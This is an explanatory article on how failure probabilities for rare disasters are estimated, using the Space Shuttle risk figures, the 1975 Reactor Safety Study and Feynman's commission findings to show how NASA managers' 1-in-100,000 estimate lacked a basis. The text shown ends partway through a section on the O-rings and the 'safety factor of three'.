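# Overconfident Risk Estimates: The Space Shuttle, the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and Numerical Claims about AI

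## How the probability of a rare disaster is estimated

In the 1980s, managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman recorded the disagreement in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a US government report also called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In a core melt, all or much of a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Reviewers later found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty of its results.

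Each of these figures is a failure probability, the chance of a specified failure per unit of exposure. For the shuttle, the unit is one flight. If the probability of losing a shuttle is 1 in 100 per flight, a programme of 100 flights has a 63% chance of losing at least one. If it is 1 in 100,000, that chance is 0.1%, and, as Feynman pointed out, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. For reactors, the unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A country with 100 reactors accumulates 100 reactor-years every calendar year, so if the probability of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, it would have one about every 200 years on average.

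Analysts can estimate the probability of a rare disaster by counting how often similar systems have failed, or by dividing the system into its parts and combining their failure probabilities.

### Counting past failures

A base rate is the frequency with which similar things have failed in the past. For rockets, it can be calculated from thousands of launches. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) cites 390 failures in 4,378 launch attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Feynman used a range safety officer's study of solid-fuel rockets, which found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25.

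The two counts differ by more than a factor of two, and neither is clearly right for the shuttle, because someone has to judge which past cases are similar enough. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, since the raw count included the first few flights of new designs. He allowed that special care with parts and inspection might bring the figure below 1 in 100. These rates are per rocket, and the shuttle carried two solid rockets, so he doubled them to get a rate per flight.

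Failure rates also change over time. The American Thor rocket failed in 5 of its first 10 launches. In the launch vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the probability of loss typically fell by half after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each hidden fault after it appeared. An average over a rocket's whole history therefore understates the risk of its early flights and overstates the risk of its later ones.

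### Building the figure up from parts

When a whole system has failed too rarely to estimate its failure rate directly, there may still be enough failures of its pumps, valves and switches to estimate theirs. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists accident sequences, estimates the probability and consequences of each, and adds up the results. It relies on two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts from an initial fault. According to *Event tree*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), it branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works, until every path ends in safe recovery or in damage to the reactor core. A fault tree traces the failure of one system back to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. According to NRC's *Fault tree*, the tracing continues down to a level at which failure data exist. NRC's *Top event*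 explains that each safety system named along the top of the event tree is the starting point of a fault tree.

A hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling water once every ten years. Two backup pumps are then supposed to start, and either one is enough to cool the reactor. If neither starts, the crew has an hour to restore cooling by other means, and fails one time in ten.

The analyst uses a fault tree to calculate the probability that both pumps fail. Suppose that out of every 10,000 times a pump is needed, its motor fails to start 5 times, its valve sticks 3 times, and a technician has left it switched off 2 times. Any one of these disables the pump, so the analyst adds them (an "or" gate) and gets 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The system fails only if both pumps fail (an "and" gate), so the analyst multiplies 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 1,000 and gets 1 in a million. The NRC's training text,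 *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), gives the same calculation for two amplifiers in parallel.

The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently. If the technician who left one pump switched off also serviced the other, they do not. A common-cause failure is one cause that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, and analysts can put it into the fault tree as a separate route to the loss of both pumps. Write *p* for the failure probability of one pump and *b* for the share of its failures that have a shared cause. Then

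P(both fail) ≈ *b* × *p* + ((1 − *b*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *b* at 5%, the shared-cause term is 0.00005 and the independent term is 0.0000009. Both pumps fail about once in 20,000 demands, fifty times as often as the simple multiplication implied. The event tree carries the difference through to the accident itself:

| Path after normal cooling is lost | Frequency if pumps are independent | Frequency if 5% of failures have a shared cause |
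|---|---|---|
| At least one pump starts: safe | about 1 in 10 reactor-years | about 1 in 10 reactor-years |
| Both pumps fail, crew restores cooling: safe | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| Both pumps fail, crew fails: core melt | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million |

The 5% assumed for the invented pair is on the high side for real pumps. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) draws on a database of common-cause failures at US reactors that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the NRC. It reports that when a failure occurs in a pair of like components, the chance that a shared cause disables both is about 4% on data from 1991 to 2005, and about 2% on data from 1997 to 2015. These are averages, and the figure varies widely between components. It is 3.65% for the motor-driven pumps of one backup cooling system failing to start, and 15% for a plant's water-intake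 screens clogging in extreme conditions. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07% for motor-driven pumps of all kinds failing to start. Even at 1.07%, the invented pair would fail about once in 86,000 demands, nearly twelve times as often as if the failures were independent. The shared-cause term is the larger one whenever *b* is greater than *p*, which is nearly always the case for reliable equipment.

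Extra copies of a component add less safety when a shared cause can disable them all. A third pump would cut the failure probability a thousandfold if pumps failed independently. In the 1997–2015 data, the chance that a shared cause disables all three components in a group of three is about 0.5%, compared with 2% for both components in a pair, so a third pump cuts the probability about fourfold.

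Analysts estimate these shares by counting past failures. US plants recorded 164 common-cause failures from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, many of them partial. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make future estimates steadily harder.

Another kind of error comes from what the analyst leaves out of the diagrams. Vesely and colleagues describe an analysis that covers only events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more. Engineers then duplicate the equipment, which reduces the probability of those events to 1 in a million. Omitted events with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 now dominate the risk, so the system is a hundred times less safe than the calculation implies. In a more mundane example, the hardware has a 1 in a million chance of failing in a given month, but staff switch the system off for a five-minute check every month, which makes it unavailable about one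 ten-thousandth of the time. They warn that when a calculation yields something like 10⁻¹⁶, the system will fail much sooner "in a way not considered".

### What a run of successes can show

A record without failures can be used to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. If each trial has failure probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The paper states the rule for *n* above 30, though it is still fairly accurate slightly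 below that.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last flight. At 95% confidence, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 12.5% on the probability of failure per flight, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%. This record therefore ruled out only failure probabilities above about 1 in 8. It did little to settle the dispute between the engineers, who estimated 1 in 100, and the managers, who estimated 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% if the engineers were right and 99.98% if the managers were right. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have ended up giving the managers' estimate a probability of about 56% and the engineers' about 44%.

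To show by flying alone that the risk of losing a shuttle was no more than 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one flight a day. Reactor regulators had the same problem. The staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set an informal goal of 1 in 10 million for any single accident scenario. Wellock (2021) observes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that such goals could not be verified without generations of operating experience. By the 3/*n* rule, verifying a goal of that size per reactor-year would take 30 million reactor-years without the accident. Benjamin and colleagues put the world's total experience at about 15,000 reactor-years.

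The upper limit is also easy to misuse as an estimate. A planner who took 12.5% as the shuttle's failure probability would have expected three losses in the first 24 flights, which had none. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue that using upper limits in later calculations to be cautious can backfire, and that it is better "to be candid than conservative". They favour Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution expressing earlier beliefs (the prior) and revise it using the record.

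When the record holds no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. After 24 safe flights, two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average failure probabilities of 3.8% and 2.0%. An analyst who instead starts from the base rate of 1 in 25 for other rockets, and gives it the weight of 100 earlier flights, gets 4 failures in 124, or 3.2%. The analyst has to judge how much weight the other rockets deserve, but others can inspect that judgment.

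### Uncertainty bands

An estimate's uncertainty band is the range in which analysts say the true value probably lies. They often choose a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Because small probabilities range over many powers of ten, analysts tend to state the band as a factor. For example, 1 in 20,000, give or take a factor of 3, means anything from 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 7,000.

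When an estimate is based on counted failures, the width of its uncertainty range depends mostly on how many there were. An analyst who has seen three can say with 90% confidence only that the expected number lay between 0.8 and 7.8, nearly a tenfold range. With 390 failures, the range narrows to about 8% on either side of the estimate. But that range applies to the average rocket launched between 1957 and 1999. It excludes the much larger uncertainty about whether a new vehicle resembles that average.

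When analysts build an estimate from parts, they give each component its own uncertainty band and calculate how the errors combine in the trees. Suppose each backup pump's failure probability is uncertain by a factor of 3. If both pumps are at the upper limit, 3 in 1,000, the independent calculation gives about 1 in 110,000 for the loss of both. The estimate with 5% shared causes, 1 in 20,000, is well outside the band. More careful work on the pump data would not have widened the band enough, because the mistake was assuming that the pumps fail independently. Model uncertainty is the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong, and a band computed from the inputs alone does not include it.

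A central estimate can be about right even when its uncertainty range is much too narrow. An analyst may overlook shared causes of failure, which makes the estimate too low, and elsewhere assume that every minor fault is fatal, which makes it too high. If these errors roughly cancel, the estimate is close to the truth only by luck, and the analyst had no grounds for the confidence that the narrow range expresses. A reviewer can find the errors only by examining the method, because comparing the central estimate with later accidents would not reveal them.

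A wider uncertainty band raises the average estimated rate of accidents, even if the median stays the same. Suppose the median estimate of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so that the true rate is as likely to be above that as below it. Suppose also that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption in this work. High values then pull the average up further than low values pull it down. If the 90% band extends a factor of 3 either side of the median, the average rate is 1 in 16,000. With a factor of 10 it is 1 in 7,500, and with a factor of 30 it is about 1 in 2,400. A regulator who wants to know how many accidents to expect from a fleet of reactors has to use the average, and so needs an accurate band as well as an accurate median.

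## Where the shuttle figure of 1 in 100,000 came from

The figure of 1 in 100,000 comes from a safety analysis that NASA's Johnson Space Center published in 1985. The analysis rated one kind of booster failure as "remote", and one of its tables gave that word a value of 1 in 100,000. It did not calculate the chance of losing a shuttle. A year later NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the same number was the agency's design objective. NASA had avoided numerical risk assessment since the Apollo moon programme, and returned to it only because a presidential directive required a safety review before any launch of plutonium.

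### The Apollo study

During Apollo, NASA hired General Electric to carry out a full probabilistic risk assessment of landing a man on the moon and bringing him back. Haggai Cohen, NASA's deputy chief engineer at the time, recalled in IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) that the company put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's Administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" if they became public, and he ended the work. NASA then "studiously stayed away" from such assessments, Cohen said.

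This account comes from Cohen's memory, but other officials gave similar ones. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for Apollo, recalled that NASA "threw all that garbage out and got down to work". The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed* reports that Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer in 1986, told a House hearing that the Apollo estimates were "so pessimistic that we threw away the study".

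Apollo's success rate was far higher than 5%. Six of the seven crews that set out to land on the moon did so. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of six or more successes in seven was about 1 in 10 million. The seventh crew, on Apollo 13, couldn't land because an oxygen tank exploded, but they returned safely. Three astronauts died in a launch pad fire during a rehearsal in 1967, but NASA then flew eleven crewed Apollo missions without a death.

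General Electric's figure was therefore much too low for the missions that NASA flew. It may have been less wrong about the spacecraft as it stood when the analysts studied it, before people acted to reduce the danger. After the fire, NASA made reliability a concern at every level and let working engineers challenge a design at any time, according to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Designers of later spacecraft also cut down on combustible materials.

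After Apollo, NASA had good reason to distrust that one calculation, but little evidence about how safe its spacecraft were. Eleven flights without a death in space show, at 95% confidence, only that the probability of losing the crew was below about 24% per flight. Jones, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that success made NASA overconfident, and that the decision to end risk analysis was the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident. The second claim is harder to accept, because Jones also blames the political need to cut launch costs, and the later shuttle studies show that officials could commission a risk estimate and then overrule the data in it.

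NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis instead of numerical risk assessment. In this method, engineers consider what would happen if each part of the hardware failed. They put a part in Criticality 1 if its failure could kill the crew or destroy the vehicle, in Criticality 2 if it could end the mission, and in Criticality 3 otherwise. These categories rank failures by severity, not likelihood. A part that fails once in 50 flights and a part that fails once in a million both belong in Criticality 1 if the failure of each could destroy the shuttle. In 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that NASA's analyses did not address the relative probabilities of failures and so did not measure risk. Cohen said that engineers worked out a probability only for an individual failure mode, when they had to justify accepting "a single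 failure point".

### The promise of airliner safety

NASA meant the shuttle to be a reusable craft that would fly like an airliner. Crews would wear shirtsleeves during takeoff and landing, and passengers would eventually include schoolteachers, politicians and journalists. A NASA task group wrote in 1969 that it was "desirable" to make crews and passengers as safe as people aboard "present day commercial jet aircraft". This was a goal, set years before there was a vehicle to assess.

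The aim became politically important in the early 1970s, when President Nixon, Congress and the Office of Management and Budget all doubted that the shuttle was worth its cost. The budget office told NASA to hire an outside contractor to compare the shuttle's cost-effectiveness with that of other launch systems. John Logsdon, a space policy scholar at George Washington University, wrote that no earlier space programme had faced an independent economic evaluation of this kind. He thought the evaluation led NASA to believe that it had to propose a shuttle able to launch every foreseeable payload more cheaply than the alternatives.

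That plan needed a low failure probability. A fleet that flew 25 times a year with a 1 in 100 chance of loss per flight would lose a vehicle every four years on average, and each shuttle cost about $3 billion. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director of launch vehicles and propulsion, told IEEE Spectrum that under this pressure some people at the agency "began to confuse desire with reality". He said they assessed risk based on what they thought was acceptable and did not verify the assessment.

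By the first launch in April 1981, NASA was assuring the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Joe Sutter, a former Boeing design chief who served on the Challenger commission, said that an airliner has a backup for virtually every part, but that the failure of any one of several hundred parts could destroy the shuttle.

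### The studies for launching plutonium

NASA planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. Galileo got its electricity from two generators that used the heat of decaying plutonium. Each held about 9.2 kg of plutonium dioxide, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under the directive, either the president or the director of the White House science office had to examine the safety of such a launch before approving it. The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel, with members from NASA, the Energy Department and the Defense Department, had to establish the risk that an accident would scatter the plutonium, so it needed the probability of a catastrophic launch accident. Several studies followed because NASA repeatedly changed the upper stage that would send Galileo on from Earth orbit.

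The J. H. Wiggins Company, a California consultancy, produced the first study in three volumes between 1979 and 1982. The company estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its payload during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and identified the two solid-fuel boosters as the greatest danger. It had gathered launch records for earlier solid rockets, which had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34.

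The Space Shuttle Range Safety Ad Hoc Committee, which oversaw the study, chose lower failure rates than those for the shuttle's boosters because the record included motors that were 10 to 20 years old. The study called this an "engineering judgment." The committee "decided to assume" a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each booster. It then added a second value of 1 in 10,000, citing improvements in design and manufacture that would make the motors fit to carry people. The first value is 17 times lower than the best rate in the record, and the second is about 170 times lower.

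The committee had a reasonable point about old motors, because a historical average includes failures from each design's early flights. But the study included no calculation of how much safer the improvements made a booster, and the round figures of 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 10,000 suggest that nobody had done one. The results are also inconsistent. Two boosters at 1 in 1,000 each give a risk of 1 in 500 per flight, which already exceeds the upper end of the range IEEE Spectrum reports for the whole vehicle.

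In 1983 Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work in a Teledyne Energy Systems study for the Air Force. They wrote that Wiggins had presented launch data from several missile programmes and then disregarded it, making an "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction". They found "no quantitative justification at all" for the lower values. They reanalysed the data and concluded that the boosters' track record suggested a failure rate of around 1 in 100.

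Other accounts give 1 in 35 for the same study. The Harvard Crimson's *Mass. Rep. Demands Explanation on Booster*, which relied on a Boston Globe report, explains that this means one booster failure in every 35 shuttle launches. Since each launch used two boosters, the rate is one failure per 70 boosters, which agrees fairly well with "around one-in-a-hundred" if that is a rounded rate for a single booster. The table gives all the booster estimates both per launch and per booster.

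| Estimate | Per booster | Per flight, with two boosters |
|---|---|---|
| Record of earlier solid rockets, from Wiggins | 1 in 59 to 1 in 34 | about 1 in 30 to 1 in 17 |
| Teledyne, as the newspapers reported it | about 1 in 70 | 1 in 35 |
| Teledyne, rounded figure | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 50 |
| Ad Hoc Committee, first value | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Ad Hoc Committee, second value | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

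The Harvard Crimson also reported that the Air Force estimate was about ten times higher than the one NASA officially used, which matches the gap between Teledyne's 1 in 100 and the committee's 1 in 1,000. In the same article, 1 in 100,000 is NASA's estimate of the chance of a breach in the material holding the plutonium. Such a breach should be much rarer than the loss of a booster or a shuttle, because engineers designed the containers to survive an explosion.

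### How "remote" became 1 in 100,000

In 1985, the Johnson Space Center produced NASA's own safety analysis for Galileo. It gave a probability level to each possible hardware failure listed in a set of worksheets, and assigned level 2 to a fracture of a solid rocket's case or of the joints between its segments. In a separate table, level 2 corresponded to a probability of 1 in 100,000 and was described as "remote", meaning "so unlikely, it can be assumed that this hazard will not be experienced".

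The number therefore contains no more information than the word. An engineer who chose "remote" expressed confidence that the case would hold, but did not have to consider whether it would fail once in 10,000 flights or once in a million. If the table had equated "remote" with 1 in 10,000, the same worksheet would have produced a risk estimate ten times higher. A failure much like the one on that worksheet destroyed Challenger when hot gas burned through the seals in a joint of its right booster.

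The rating also covered only one way of losing a shuttle. Suppose that 300 parts could each destroy the vehicle by failing, in line with Sutter's "several hundred", and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing per flight. If the failures are independent, NASA would lose a shuttle about once every 330 flights on average, even though every critical part met a goal of 1 in 100,000. For the whole vehicle to reach 1 in 100,000, each part would need a failure probability of about 1 in 30 million.

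The space center's accident tables for the mission had a similarly narrow purpose. Ernest Johnson (1985), of the contractor Monsanto Research Corporation, reproduced one in *Light-Weight Radioisotope Heater Unit Safety Analysis Report (LWRHU-SAR)*, a study of Galileo's small plutonium heaters. The table lists probabilities for several kinds of explosion in each phase of the mission. It covers only accidents severe enough to release plutonium. It ends once the upper stage has sent the spacecraft out of Earth orbit, so it excludes accidents during the shuttle's return, like Columbia's breakup in 2003.

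The most violent accident in that table was a malfunction of the left booster in the first two seconds of flight, with a shock of 2,000 pounds per square inch. Officials said they were confident that Galileo's generators would survive such a shock. But the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Asks if Haste Imperiled Nuclear Satellite Safety* (1986) described a letter in which Representative Edward Markey pointed out that a test blast in 1984 had destroyed a generator at only 1,300 pounds per square inch. Because the generators' strength was unproven, the case for launching them depended more on the boosters being reliable.

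### Silveira's testimony

The dispute over the boosters was unresolved when Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986. The safety panel had put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, and NASA held to 1 in 100,000. On 4 March, two House subcommittees questioned both sides at a hearing on launching plutonium generators.

Colonel John Joyce, the Pentagon's member of the panel, testified that the panel "couldn't stretch the historical data" to reach NASA's figure. The panel's own figure was already generous given that data, which its analysts had taken from 1,903 earlier launches of solid rockets. At the failure rates Wiggins found, that many launches would produce between 32 and 56 failures. At 1 in 1,000 they would produce about two, and at NASA's 1 in 100,000 the chance of at least one failure would be about 2%.

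Silveira objected that the analysts had ignored advances in rocket design and the extra safety margins in rockets built to carry people. He called 1 in 1,000 "probably a little pessimistic" and said the actual risk "would be 10 to the minus 5, and that is our design ...". When asked how NASA had arrived at the number, he said it came from "engineering judgment in review of the design". He said NASA had not used a statistical database because it did not think it had one.

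In his answer, Silveira treated a design goal as if it were a measurement. Engineers can aim for a given failure probability, but showing that they achieved it takes evidence from tests, flights or similar rockets. NASA did review the design, and a careful review can find and remove faults. But Silveira described no way for reviewers to tell a booster that fails once in 100,000 flights from one that fails once in 1,000. Either would look sound on paper, and either would very probably have worked on its first 24 flights.

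NASA officials did not all use the same number. Bryan O'Connor, who later directed shuttle operations, told the Los Angeles Times that before Challenger the agency had estimated the probability of losing a shuttle at 1 in 10,000. That matches the lower end of the Wiggins range and, unlike the Johnson rating, refers to the whole vehicle. Feynman attributed 1 in 100,000 to management and read it as a claim about the shuttle, which is how the figure became famous. Silveira's testimony gave him some grounds for that reading, since a booster failure would almost certainly destroy the vehicle, so the vehicle can be no safer than its boosters. But the documents support a narrower description, that NASA managers applied 1 in 100,000 to the boosters as a goal and to particular failures as a rating, and spoke of it as the actual risk without having calculated it.

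### Why NASA preferred judgment to numbers

According to the 1985 analysis, NASA decided early in the programme not to use probability numbers in the shuttle's design because the amount of testing required to verify them was "not considered practical". This is correct for very small probabilities, since verifying 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 firings without a failure. But without that testing, NASA had no test results to support its own figure of 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 1,000. More modest claims could be checked. Launch records could show whether a failure rate near 1 in 50 was typical of solid rockets, and NASA could have started from there.

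NASA's second reason was that standard failure data were pessimistic for crewed flight, because the agency held its contractors to stricter requirements. Apollo had lent this view some support, and Feynman also gave some credit for special care. The argument supports lowering the historical failure rate, but it doesn't establish by how much. To get from the best historical rate, 1 in 59, to 1 in 100,000, NASA had to reduce it by a factor of about 1,700.

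Willoughby rejected statistical testing on principle. He told IEEE Spectrum that a test gives "only a snapshot under particular conditions" and that a good result can create false security when real conditions differ. His warning applied to Challenger, which took off in colder weather than any earlier shuttle. It is a good reason to doubt a low risk estimate based on a few successful tests, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether, because a judgment based on reviewing the design also depends on the conditions the reviewers had in mind.

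Cost also limited the data NASA collected. NASA did not fit its components with indicators of how long they had run, although the 1985 authors thought that staff could estimate the hours or cycles fairly accurately. George Rodney, NASA's head of safety and reliability after Challenger, said that collecting such data was not hard but was "expensive and a big bookkeeping problem". His deputy, James Ehl, said that NASA normally certified a component and then moved on. After 28 flights, he said, people assumed that NASA had 28 times as much data, when it had perhaps three or four tests from the first development flights.

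Because NASA did not believe in statistical risk assessment, it did not collect the data that such assessments need, and the lack of data then became a reason to rely on judgment. Benjamin Buchbinder, who managed the risk programme that NASA set up after the accident, thought that probabilistic assessments were valuable mainly because engineers learned about a system's weak points while making them. If he was right, NASA missed a chance to learn about the shuttle's weak points, even if the final number would have been unreliable. The booster seals had been damaged on earlier flights, with worse damage in cold weather, and members of the presidential commission repeatedly asked witnesses why nobody had systematically compared the damage with launch temperatures before Challenger's last flight.

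## How Feynman tested the shuttle figures

Feynman was a member of the Challenger commission, which printed his findings as Appendix F of its report. He checked NASA's claims about three parts of the shuttle: the solid-fuel boosters, the liquid-fuel main engines, and the flight computers with their sensors and controls. He concluded that the chance of failure was "of the order of a percent" per flight, and added that it was difficult to be more accurate. Nobody made a similar study of the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, or of the external tank that held the engines' fuel.

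### The record of earlier rockets

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights. He had to decide whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges that would let ground controllers destroy it if it was falling towards a city. In a lecture about the commission, Feynman (1987) recalled Ullian's account of arguing with senior NASA officials, who said the shuttle was too safe to need the charges and put the probability of failure at 1 in 100,000. Ullian started from the past rate of 1 in 25 and arrived at about 1 in 100, which he thought was high enough to justify the charges. If this second-hand account is accurate, managers applied 1 in 100,000 to the shuttle itself, whereas the 1985 Johnson analysis applied it only to the fracture of a booster's case or joints.

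Feynman's adjusted failure rates of 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 per rocket become 1 in 25 and 1 in 50 per flight, because the shuttle had two boosters. He thought 1 in 1,000 per rocket was probably out of reach with the technology of the time.

Feynman gave no calculation for these adjustments, and the appendix does not divide the 121 failures by age or type of rocket, so a reader cannot check whether halving the rate was right. But his reductions were small compared with NASA's. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would be a 40-fold improvement on the record. For the boosters to destroy a shuttle only once in 100,000 flights, each of the two would have to fail only once in 200,000, an 8,000-fold improvement.

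NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets. They wrote that in crewed flight the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also found it inconsistent that the officials refused to estimate reliability from the history of solid rockets but cited the history of crewed missions to defend their confidence. That history was short, and American crews before the shuttle had all launched on liquid-fuel rockets.

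Feynman also answered the argument that nobody could test such small probabilities. If the true probability of failure was much higher than 1 in 100,000, faults and near-failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, as they had on the shuttle. Near-failures do not give a precise accident rate, because nobody knows how many of them occur for each disaster. But a vehicle that fails once in 100,000 flights should not have damaged its booster seals repeatedly in its first 24 flights.

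Ullian's count includes 121 failures, enough that chance adds little error: the 90% range for the average failure rate is about 1 in 28 to 1 in 21. It is harder to tell whether the shuttle's boosters were comparable to those rockets. By the end of Challenger's last flight, NASA had launched 50 boosters and one had failed, matching Feynman's figure for mature rockets. But one failure in 50 is consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 in 11 to nearly 1 in 1,000, so the match only weakly confirms his figure.

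The count therefore supports a booster risk of around 1 in 100 per flight, to within a factor of several, and makes 1 in 100,000 very hard to defend. It gives only a minimum risk for the whole shuttle, because it leaves out every other cause of loss. Columbia's breakup, for example, began when foam from the external tank struck its wing, which no one could have predicted from the history of solid rockets.

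### The main engines

The three main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined them to find out whether the weaknesses he had seen in the booster programme existed elsewhere in NASA. He also had better data on them, because NASA had run the engines many times on test stands.

In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this equaled 500 single-engine missions, with one serious failure every 31. That rate would overstate the risk for later engines, because 13 of the failures came in the first 125,000 seconds and only three in the next 125,000. Engineers had found and fixed many of the early faults. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise, which gives a probability of 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

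The guess fits the trend. If failures kept falling in the same ratio as the drop from 13 to 3, there would be a little under one in the next 250,000 seconds, compared with six if the improvement had stopped.

If each of the three engines has a surprise on 1 mission in 500, about one mission in 167 will have one. Some failures would affect only one engine, so the shuttle could abort its mission using the other two. Feynman therefore said only that surprises alone ruled out a probability of mission failure below 1 in 500. This amounts to assuming that one surprise in three would be serious enough to cause mission failure, and he had no data on that share. He also left known faults out of the 1 in 500. He listed 13 engine problems and marked eight as probably solved. The other five were cracks in the turbine blades of two high-pressure pumps, cracks in sheet metal, flaking bearings, and a vibration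 that made some engines unusable.

The engines also show how far a machine can fall short of its design objective, and a design objective was all that Silveira could offer for the boosters. NASA designed the engines to last 55 missions, but technicians had to replace the high-pressure fuel pump every three or four missions and the oxygen pump every five or six. Feynman blamed the order in which NASA had worked. Aircraft engine makers usually test materials first, then parts, then the whole engine. NASA put the whole engine together after little study of its parts, so faults were expensive to trace and sometimes impossible to fix without a redesign.

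The people who knew the engines disagreed widely about their reliability:

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a flight to fail | Chance of at least one such failure in 24 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Feynman, as a minimum | 1 in 500 | 5% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 | 8% |
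| An independent engineer who consulted for NASA | 1 to 2 in 100 | 21% to 38% |

The split between engineers and managers was less clear than Feynman's opening summary implied. Rocketdyne's engineers put the risk ten times higher than management did, but 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Rocketdyne had an interest in its engine's reputation, though Feynman did not say how its engineers reached their figure. The consultant's estimate looks too high in retrospect, since no main engine destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights. If the risk had been 2 in 100 per flight, the chance of no such loss would have been about 7%, although later improvements to the engines make this a rough comparison.

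### Three engineers and a manager

The lecture describes more fully how Feynman collected some of these numbers. He had asked to talk to a few engine engineers at Marshall without their managers, but managers came anyway, with a bound 123-page presentation. After two hours, Judson Lovingood, a manager who had trained as an engineer, pointed out that they had covered 20 pages. To save time, Feynman asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. Lovingood said they did not.

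Feynman then asked Lovingood and three engineers to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all put it at about 1 in 200. Lovingood wrote "Cannot quantify" and described the tests and experience from which NASA judged reliability. When Feynman pressed him for a number, Lovingood said he was 100% confident of success, then corrected this to 100% "minus epsilon", or minus a tiny amount. Feynman asked how large epsilon was, and Lovingood said 1 in 100,000.

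The appendix gives the Marshall engineers' figure as 1 in 300, and Feynman did not explain the difference. This hardly matters, because management's figure was several hundred times lower. The engineers' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three worked on the same engine and had probably seen the same data and discussed it.

Feynman accused Lovingood of "weaseling" with his first answer, but it accurately described NASA's practice. Lovingood gave a number only when Feynman insisted, and it was the same number that others at NASA had given for a fractured booster case, a whole booster and the whole shuttle. Calculation would hardly have given the same result for all four, so the number looks more like a conventional way of saying "extremely unlikely".

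### The O-rings and the "safety factor of three"

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. Each ring was about 6 mm thick and 11 metres in circumference. When the booster fired, pressure bowed its walls outwards and opened the joint slightly, so the rubber had to expand within a fraction of a second to seal the gap. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, consulted the rubber's manufacturer. According to Feynman, the manufacturer replied that O-rings were not meant for such a use and that it could give no advice.

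On several flights, hot gas eroded the rings or blew past them. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of a ring's radius, about a millimetre. Engineers had found in an experiment that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep. When officials considered whether Challenger was safe to fly, they cited these two facts as evidence of "a safety factor of three".

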